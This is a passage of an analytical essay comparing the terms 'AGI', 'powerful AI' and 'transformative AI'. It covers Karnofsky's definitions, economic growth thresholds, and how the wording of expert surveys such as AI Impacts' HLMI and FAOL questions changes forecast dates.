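The history partly supports them, since Goertzel wanted a name for AI at the human level "and beyond", and many of the same people discussed all three ideas. But people can use a word without sharing the beliefs of those who introduced it. Fisher and Severini use "AGI" throughout their paper for AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, without accepting that it must transform society. Someone could want to build it to improve hospitals and have no interest in enhancing humans. The criticism applies better to particular research programmes than to the term. It may help explain why companies pursued one machine that does everything instead of the many separate services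 that Drexler proposed.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". In its view, companies say AGI is close and then use its future benefits to justify almost any present harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people won't organise themselves to solve the problem anyway and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Schmidt's argument leaves out how an AGI would cut emissions. A machine could score 100 percent on all ten abilities Hendrycks lists and still be unable to make governments cooperate.

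Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in saying that AGI has arrived. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* presents Huang as mostly trying to sell the next generation of chips. But Nvidia's interest in the claim doesn't make it false, and a company could make the same pitch with "superintelligence" or no special term.

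AI Now also cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates models like Astra, and the respondents may not all have meant the same thing by "AGI".

Todd points out that people can also use the term "AGI" to play AI down. They can argue that if AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, AGI was never a big deal and the warnings about it can be dismissed. He wants to keep the term for something that hasn't happened yet so that people take the change seriously when it comes.

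### Fuzzy cloud or useful line

Toner thinks it is too late for that. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI was far off, people could use the term and understand each other well enough. Now AI meets some definitions but not others, so the term no longer has a clear meaning. One person may mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not.

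She recommends that anyone predicting a major change name the milestone that would cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for its energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them. The first brings back the claim of feedback and the second the question of the outcome, neither of which is part of the term AGI.

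For AI far beyond today's, Toner suggests "superintelligence", because she thinks it is still far enough away for the word to have a clear meaning. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of the word were already appearing. Microsoft's narrow medical "superintelligence" is a good example, and the word may soon lose its clear meaning too.

Todd largely accepts her practical advice. He tells readers to check which definition a speaker means and to use a more precise term whenever they can. But he thinks most of the prominent definitions have enough in common to judge whether AGI has arrived, and that in early 2026 it had not. This is a good reply to the charge that the word is meaningless, but it helps less when a system meets one of those definitions but not another, as Astra might.

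In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote about "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he found imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. Bostrom had objected to "singularity" for similar reasons. By "powerful AI", Amodei meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten times human speed or more. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

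Amodei's term "powerful AI" sounds more modest than AGI but sets a much higher threshold. The standard is a Nobel Prize winner rather than a well-educated adult, and millions of fast copies would come close to what Bostrom called speed and collective superintelligence. Because Amodei's description includes both the number of copies and their speed, rapid progress is more likely from any system that fits it. The word "powerful" also implies that capability brings power, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. A "country of geniuses" would still need laboratories, money and permission to run its experiments.

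## Transformative AI: a definition by effects

Unlike "superintelligence" and "AGI", which describe what a machine can do, "transformative AI" (TAI) describes a machine's effect on the world, so a system can qualify without being much like a human mind. Holden Karnofsky coined the term in May 2016, when he led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and was planning to make risks from advanced AI one of its main priorities that year.

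### A category for a funder

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with a question that Open Philanthropy asked about every cause: how many people would it affect, and how deeply? The organisation practised "hits-based giving", accepting that many grants would fail as long as a few succeeded on a huge scale, so it considered extreme possibilities even when they were unlikely. In American policy, an extreme success might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes called for a still larger yardstick, the most significant developments in history. He thought most causes could not compare with these developments, but that AI might.

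In his first definition, which he called rough, an AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions because he believed that both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. The comparison does not depend on whether a machine is conscious or has emotions, so he set those debates aside.

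This leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. It could do everything that human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, without help and for about what human workers would cost.
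3. It is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition "strictly implies the other", though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. An AI could meet condition 2 by being able to do half the world's work, but never be used to do it, and so might not meet the first definition. An AI could also meet the first definition and none of the three conditions. For example, an AI might help human scientists invent a source of energy that changes civilisation, but depend on them at every stage. It would arguably have set off the transition, but it couldn't have done the research unaided, and a power station is not an AI technology.

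The detailed definition is also less concrete than it looks. Conditions 1 and 3 both refer back to a transition of the same enormous size, so nobody can confirm them before it happens. Only condition 2 can be tested in advance.

Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "AGI" for two reasons. First, narrower systems might have different benefits and risks, which a funder should also consider. Second, his forecast relied on there being many paths to transformative AI, some of which didn't involve copying most of what a brain does. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more. He based this estimate largely on private conversations, especially with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and didn't expect it to convince outsiders.

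A broad definition makes such a forecast easier to defend, because every extra path to TAI can only raise the probability. But it also makes the forecast less useful. Someone who knew for certain that TAI would arrive by 2036 still wouldn't know whether to prepare for mass unemployment, rapid scientific progress or a police state.

### The industrial revolution in numbers

The phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" is ambiguous because several things could be compared. One is the growth of world output, for which the economist Robin Hanson provides figures in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He describes two million years of output as three "growth modes". Output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

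The last figure is the pace of the industrial mode alone. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, because in his model the transition from farming to industry was still under way. Shortening the doubling time from 909 years to 15 raises annual growth from 0.08 percent to about 4.7 percent, or about sixty times as fast.

A comparable transition could mean at least two things. If growth becomes sixty times as fast again, the world economy will double about every three months. If growth instead gains as many percentage points as it did before, it will rise to about 9.4 percent a year, and the economy will double in a little under eight years. Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify which of these counts, although the economy would double about thirty times as fast in the first case as in the second.

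In Hanson's fitted model, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brings a similar multiple, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

We shouldn't put much weight on this extrapolation. Hanson also fitted a four-mode model, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. In that model, the next doubling time could be anything from two or three weeks to four years. He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

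The data are also poor. Hanson's source inferred output in the distant past from population, and he had just two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had modelled such data himself, doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight here than "hand-wavy verbal debate". In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky thinks the record fits a gradual acceleration reasonably well, and sees no very strong reason why a series of growth modes should follow any pattern. He still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. The doubling times are more useful for showing how large the earlier transitions were than for predicting the next one.

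### Three invented systems

Three imaginary systems show how TAI differs from the other terms. The first is superb at biology and useless at everything else. The second can do any mental work about as well as a capable person, but a worldwide ban keeps anyone from using it. The third is a family of programs that, over sixty years, takes over the work that earned half of the world's wages in 2016.

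| System | Superintelligence? | AGI? | TAI by effects (first definition)? | TAI by the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb only at biology | No | No | Only if its discoveries change civilisation | Only if they do and it needs no human help |
| Human level, barred from use | No | Yes, on most definitions | No | Probably yes, by condition 2 |
| Half of wages over sixty years | No | Not necessarily | Doubtful | Yes, once it passes half |

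Like a chess computer, the biology system is too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and it is also too narrow to be an AGI. Whether it is transformative depends on what it discovers. Curing every cancer would save millions of lives a year, but most people would go on living and working much as before. Stopping ageing would change families, careers and pensions everywhere, so it might well qualify. The system could be equally capable in both cases. Even a system that was perfect at biology would not be transformative if biology contained no discovery of that size.

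The barred system fails Karnofsky's first definition because it doesn't precipitate a transition. It meets the second if it is cheap enough, because it can do most jobs and condition 2 doesn't require deployment. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI also disregard deployment, so the system counts as an AGI under them. For a funder who cares about impact, the first definition is more sensible as long as the ban holds. If the ban might fail next year, the funder would want a category that includes the system now.

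The sixty-year system is the hardest to classify because its effect may be too small. Its speed isn't the problem, since the industrial revolution took about a century in Britain. If everyone it replaced found other work of equal value, the same workforce would produce about twice as much, but a doubling over sixty years adds only about 1.2 percent a year to growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. At that rate it more than triples in sixty years anyway, so the automation might simply be how ordinary growth happens in this period.

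Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) observe in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably taken over more than four-fifths of the tasks that people did in 1800. They use this to argue that the share of tasks automated is a poor measure, because people move on to new tasks. Karnofsky avoided a moving target by tying condition 2 to the jobs of 2016. But by 2076 many of those jobs may have disappeared or become unimportant, and a machine that could do them all might be unremarkable.

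### Smaller meanings of "transformative"

Luke Muehlhauser, who had renamed the Singularity Institute in 2013, later worked at Open Philanthropy and had trouble with this term too. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, unless they already knew the organisation's work. He partly blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far more modest change.

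To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions implied by the term "fourth industrial revolution". An AI that mattered as much as electricity would therefore fall well short of what Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI.

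Muehlhauser called the misunderstanding understandable, and the ordinary use of the word supports this. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) cites a Deloitte report on how AI "is transforming the financial ecosystem" and a White House statement that it was already transforming American life. Even scholars used the term in different ways. The paper quotes Michael Horowitz's definition, which covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence", and so excludes superintelligence regardless of its effect on the world.

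Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels instead of one:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do so on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

All the levels involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Trying to abolish electricity today, for instance, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. But irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. The paper's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s even though better layouts are possible. The levels therefore also depend on how broad and how extreme a change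 is.

The scheme accommodates the uses that Muehlhauser complained about, but it reclassifies Karnofsky's transformative AI as "radically transformative" and uses the plain term for changes on the scale of electricity. Two people can still say "transformative AI" and mean changes of very different sizes, unless they name the scheme they are using.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also defined each level by a system's *potential* for such change. This lets people apply the term before any change has happened, and the barred system would qualify. But someone then has to judge what a system could do to society, which is harder than testing its abilities.

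### From a forecast to a growth rate

Researchers who work on AI risk used Karnofsky's term in the larger sense. The Center for the Governance of AI adopted it in 2018, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI*, which contrasts it with terms for specific capabilities. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used "biological anchors" to forecast when TAI would arrive. She estimated how much computing power it might take to train such an AI by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her forecast predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that predicting an effect requires an extra assumption. Computing power can at best indicate when a machine might have some ability, so the forecaster must separately assume that the ability will remake the world.

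Economists instead defined the term by productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine areas for economists to study, from income distribution to human well-being. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they consider AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, so it roughly measures how well an economy uses what it has.

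This threshold is precise, but it requires a much smaller acceleration than the industrial revolution, the comparison it is meant to capture. If productivity has been growing by 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. Hanson's figures imply that the industrial revolution made growth about sixty times as fast. He measured total output, which also rises with population, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for population growth alone to explain.

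Other economists use different criteria. Coefficient Giving's report calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in less than three years. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it ends either of two regularities of industrial economies, the steady growth of output per person or the stable share of income that workers receive. By their definition, AI that moved income from workers to the owners of machines could be transformative even if the economy grew no faster.

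The most detailed recent numbers come from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI developer. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three futures for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI makes output in 2030 about 1.6 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The increase is 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 32 percent in the extreme one. The paper describes only the extreme scenario's effects as transformative, although its title applies the term to all three. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output grows by 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of all income instead of today's 60, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent.

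The growth in that scenario comes mostly from machines doing existing work. Korinek and Jones also let AI speed up research, but this adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because researchers still have to wait for physical tasks. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they think the figure is probably a lower bound. Even so, the scenario shows that an economy could meet a demanding standard for TAI without an intelligence explosion.

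Actual growth is far below all of these thresholds. Syverson (2026) discusses a rise in American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, an increase of about half. AI's part in it is unclear, because the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and coincided with a rise in job changes and new businesses after the pandemic. Syverson adds that AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the higher rate lasts.

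Some economists measured effects, but others brought the machine's abilities back into the definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. This is stricter than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires only "most" such work. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a conference in September 2025 where they asked economists to assume that such a technology exists and offered Amodei's "country of geniuses" as one description of it.

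This makes sense for a conference, since economists can't study the consequences of something they have defined by its consequences. But the assumption hides a disagreement. In one of the conference papers, Ben Jones argues that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. If he is right, a country of geniuses might not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, at least for some years.

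### What the term keeps, and what it adds

Of the five claims that people once made with "singularity", TAI mainly keeps the scale of the change. It drops the threshold, because the biology system can qualify even if most of its abilities are below human level. It also drops feedback, because Karnofsky's definitions don't require a machine to improve itself or its successors. The comparison with the two earlier revolutions usually implies acceleration, since both made economies grow faster. But if a government used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, that might satisfy condition 3 even while the economy stagnated.

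The definition also doesn't include unpredictability. Karnofsky thought that trying to forecast when TAI would arrive might be entirely futile, but Vinge claimed that what comes afterwards is unpredictable. The definition requires only that the outcome be large. A machine that killed everyone would surely have caused a transition "more significant" than the industrial revolution, but it would fail the economists' tests because productivity does not grow when nobody is left to produce or buy anything. Defining TAI by a growth rate instead of a transition therefore leaves out the outcome that worries many risk researchers most.

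The first assumption the term adds is that we can recognise the transition, which may be possible only afterwards. Hanson worked out what a new growth mode might look like if people first noticed it in 2041. That year the growth rate would rise by only 6 percent, for example from 4.7 to 5 percent a year, and few people would call this a revolution. Yet within six years the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even in hindsight the timing can be unclear, since industry became the main source of growth in 1903 according to one of his models and in 2020 according to the other.

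"Precipitates" also implies that AI is the cause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution, and that changes of this size seem to come from clusters of technologies and other social factors. Economists already can't tell how much of an extra 0.7 points of productivity growth is due to AI. A larger change would be easier to see, but cheap energy, better robots and new laws might arrive at the same time.

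Economic history supplies numbers for measuring the change, but those numbers may miss some of it. In another of the conference papers, Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out free digital services and many improvements in quality. An AI that gave everyone an excellent doctor for free might even lower GDP, because people would stop paying for consultations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) adds speed to the comparison, describing transformative AI as bringing change like that of the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". Karnofsky's definitions set no time limit, but the sixty-year system would not qualify under the 2025 description.

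"Transformative" can describe good or bad change, though in business writing the word is nearly always praise. Karnofsky left the risks for a later post, and a transition can meet either of his definitions whether or not people welcome it. The comparison to the industrial revolution is less neutral, since most readers are glad that it happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the size of that revolution with two measures of what they call human progress, economic output and the capacity to make war, which both rise steeply with industry.

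## How much the wording changes a forecast

AI researchers' forecasts can change a lot depending on which term a question uses and how that term is defined. For more than ten years, different teams have surveyed similar groups of researchers using slightly different definitions. In the most striking case, two questions that should have nearly the same answer got answers between 56 and 104 years apart in four rounds of one survey.

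### A term nobody had used before

When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they wanted a term that nobody had strong feelings about. They explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that familiar terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would have associated the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. Even "human-level intelligence" was vague and met resistance, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

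The new name didn't make the definition clear. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", since a machine might be able to do the jobs most people have without mastering most professions. Despite the new name, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. The invitation had mentioned Bostrom's upcoming book on superintelligence.

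Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 replied. Their median answer for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing was 2040. The mean was 2081, because answers could be as late as 5000 but no earlier than 2012. Reporting the mean instead of the median would have moved the date 41 years later without any change to the question.

The choice of experts mattered less than the wording. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 experts were leading AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. The median forecast was 2050 for the leading researchers and 2040 for the conference group.

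Müller and Bostrom asked separately how soon after HLMI there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimate of the chance that this would happen within thirty years of HLMI was 90 percent in the conference group and 50 percent among the leading researchers. Müller and Bostrom took care to keep familiar terms such as "superintelligence" out of the questions, and "most professions" is less demanding than Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence. But in their conclusions they report the answers as forecasts of superintelligence and describe HLMI as "overall human ability".

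### Two questions about nearly the same event

AI Impacts, the research group that reconstructed Kurzweil's arithmetic, kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning. It first surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences in 2016, and 352 responded. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's version because it covers every task instead of most professions and requires machines to beat human workers on both quality and price.

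Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labour" (FAOL) instead, which is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the machines. Both also exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

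According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" broadly enough that an occupation is a complicated task. Machines that can do every task can then do every occupation, but the reverse doesn't hold, because there may be tasks that nobody does for a living. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation of labor (FAOL) or later.

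The researchers' forecasts put it much earlier:

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 responses and the FAOL date from 774. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been similar, and the gap is unlikely to come from one group being more optimistic. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual respondent gave inconsistent dates.

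AI Impacts ran the latest round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 1,580 respondents, excluding people invited by mistake. About 10 percent of those contacted replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The gap was the smallest so far, but its size still puzzled the survey's organisers.

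Dates like 2047 and 2116 come from an averaged forecast and aren't medians of the answers, though people often call them medians. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. This makes the result sensitive to people who expect an event very late or never, which is important for explaining the gap.

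### Possible explanations of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Each explanation implies that a different change to the questions would narrow the gap.

People may think of a "task" as something small, such as writing a report, and not count running a hospital as one. If so, the gap should shrink when the question states that every occupation is a task. Some evidence from the same survey fits this explanation. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after the date for machines that can do every task, which would include solving such problems. Only about 250 people answered each question about a single task, so the three years may be noise. Even so, the date for every task should be well after the date for one hard task,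 so the HLMI group probably did not take "every" literally.

Respondents may also associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. In that case, the gap should disappear if both questions covered only desk jobs. Answers to another question make this explanation less likely. AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56. Respondents seem to have been thinking more of jobs like their own than of manual trades.

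The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be automated late. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. If this explains the gap, asking the HLMI group to name a very hard task first should move their date towards 2116. It would also suggest that the HLMI date, the one most people quote, is early partly because the survey didn't prompt that group to think of obstacles.

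Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Adding the same instruction to the FAOL question would test whether it matters. But this difference could explain the whole gap only if the FAOL group thought it quite likely that a war or other disaster would hold AI back for decades.

Finally, respondents may not have read the questions carefully. Someone who overlooks "feasibility, not adoption" could take FAOL to mean the day the last human stops working. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or some human to keep doing some labour. If so, a question about 99 percent of occupations should produce a much earlier date than one about all of them.

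An older survey suggests that a small change in the share of tasks a question specifies can change the forecast a lot. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 poll of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave an even chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it would be able to automate 99 percent.

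The way AI Impacts averages its forecasts would make any disagreement about the last few jobs look even larger. Suppose 40 percent of the FAOL group think at least one occupation will never be automatable, and the rest answer as the HLMI group did. The average reaches 50 percent only at the date when the rest put the chance at 83 percent, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. It reaches 10 percent when they put the chance at 17 percent, only a little later than the HLMI forecast reaches 10 percent. The 2023 results follow this pattern, with the HLMI and FAOL dates ten years apart for a 10 percent chance (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart for a 50 percent chance.

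The 40 percent is invented, but some people did answer "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. A large minority who doubt that the last few jobs can be automated could therefore account for much of the gap. They could have understood the question correctly and still believed that no machine will ever be able to do some occupation. But this doesn't explain why the HLMI group didn't have the same doubts about the last few tasks.

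*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, recommends combining the two sets of answers. He rates the effect on the main results as high, but is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement. If both questions are about the same event, reporting 2047 and ignoring 2116 is arbitrary. But if respondents thought the questions were about different events, a combined date describes neither.

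### The same definition in another format

Forecasts also change with the format of the question, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in which year HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023, answers in the first format put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The difference in format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions used both formats.

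Changing the definition can also leave the date almost unchanged. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave "human-level machine intelligence" an even chance by 2060. It compares this with 2058 for "high-level machine intelligence" in the 2016 survey and concludes that forecasts were stable. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the 2019 survey used a different definition, so much of the data isn't directly comparable. The two dates may be so close because respondents paid little attention to the definition, or because a change in wording and a change of opinion cancelled out. Forecasts look much less stable among people who answered both surveys, moving from 2062 in the first to 2076 in the second.

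The public may be even more sensitive to format. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in different ways how large the existential risk from AI is. The answers differed almost a millionfold, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. The experiment didn't vary the name of the technology, so it doesn't show how the public would react to "superintelligence" in place of "AGI". But it does mean that two polls using different terms might get different results for reasons unrelated to the terms.

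### Platforms and panels

Forecasting platforms try to avoid vague terms by publishing the conditions under which each question resolves. Metaculus, where anyone can register a forecast, has two questions about general AI. In July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on predictions from about 1,800 to 1,900 people.

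The weak version requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the stronger version, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, which most recent definitions of AGI leave out. A system could easily meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and fail the stronger version because it couldn't handle physical objects. A system could also meet both versions and be unable to run a business for a week, so neither date is a forecast of HLMI.

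*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a far more demanding definition, under which an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. If someone accepts that estimate and thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. A report that leaves out the condition would put it at 50 percent.

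The institute also asked whether *most panelists will agree* that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it exists. Similar wording had caused an earlier error. In 2025 the institute published a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The difference is large, because someone who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that everyone else will choose a slower one, expects the majority to reject it.

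So three definitions of general AI give 2028, 2032 and 2050. Different people made the forecasts, so the wording may not explain the whole 22-year gap. A small poll by the news site Cybernews from October 2026 avoids this problem because it asked the same 103 researchers about several terms. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, defined as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 5.9 percent thought superintelligence, defined as AI considerably better than the best experts, already existed.

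In the same poll, 26.2 percent believed that AI could already improve itself with little human help. That is slightly more than the share who believed AGI already existed, though a difference of about four people means little. At least some respondents must have thought that the feedback loop had started before AGI existed.

### What goes wrong when 2047 becomes a date for AGI

Even specialists mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey but describes HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That wording makes the gap look unsurprising, since automating most professions is easier than automating all of them. But the researchers had answered a question about every task, which makes their answers puzzling.

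A journalist who reads the same survey and writes that researchers expect AGI in 2047 is treating an even chance as an expectation. The same curve gives a 10 percent chance by 2027. The date also depends on the question, and the journalist could equally have taken 2116 from the FAOL question.

The date is also likely to be too late for AGI. Under most definitions, an AGI needn't do physical work or cost less than a person, and Hendrycks and colleagues require it only to match one well-educated adult. HLMI must do everything better and more cheaply than the people it would replace. If the survey's date of 2047 for HLMI is right, a machine that meets the lower standard would probably exist years earlier.

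Experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave 2040 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those polled in 2016 gave 2061. The difference is poor evidence that researchers became more pessimistic, because the later definition of HLMI was much stricter and the respondents were different. The 2040 date is also a median of answers, while 2061 comes from an averaged curve. Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are safer because its questions stayed almost the same, and its date has moved earlier in every round.

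Calling 2047 the date of the *singularity* is the opposite error. HLMI is only a threshold, so forecasting when it will be reached doesn't predict acceleration. AI Impacts asked about acceleration separately in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. The chances of machines vastly better than humans at all professions were lower, at 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty, so researchers evidently don't treat acceleration and superintelligence as one event.

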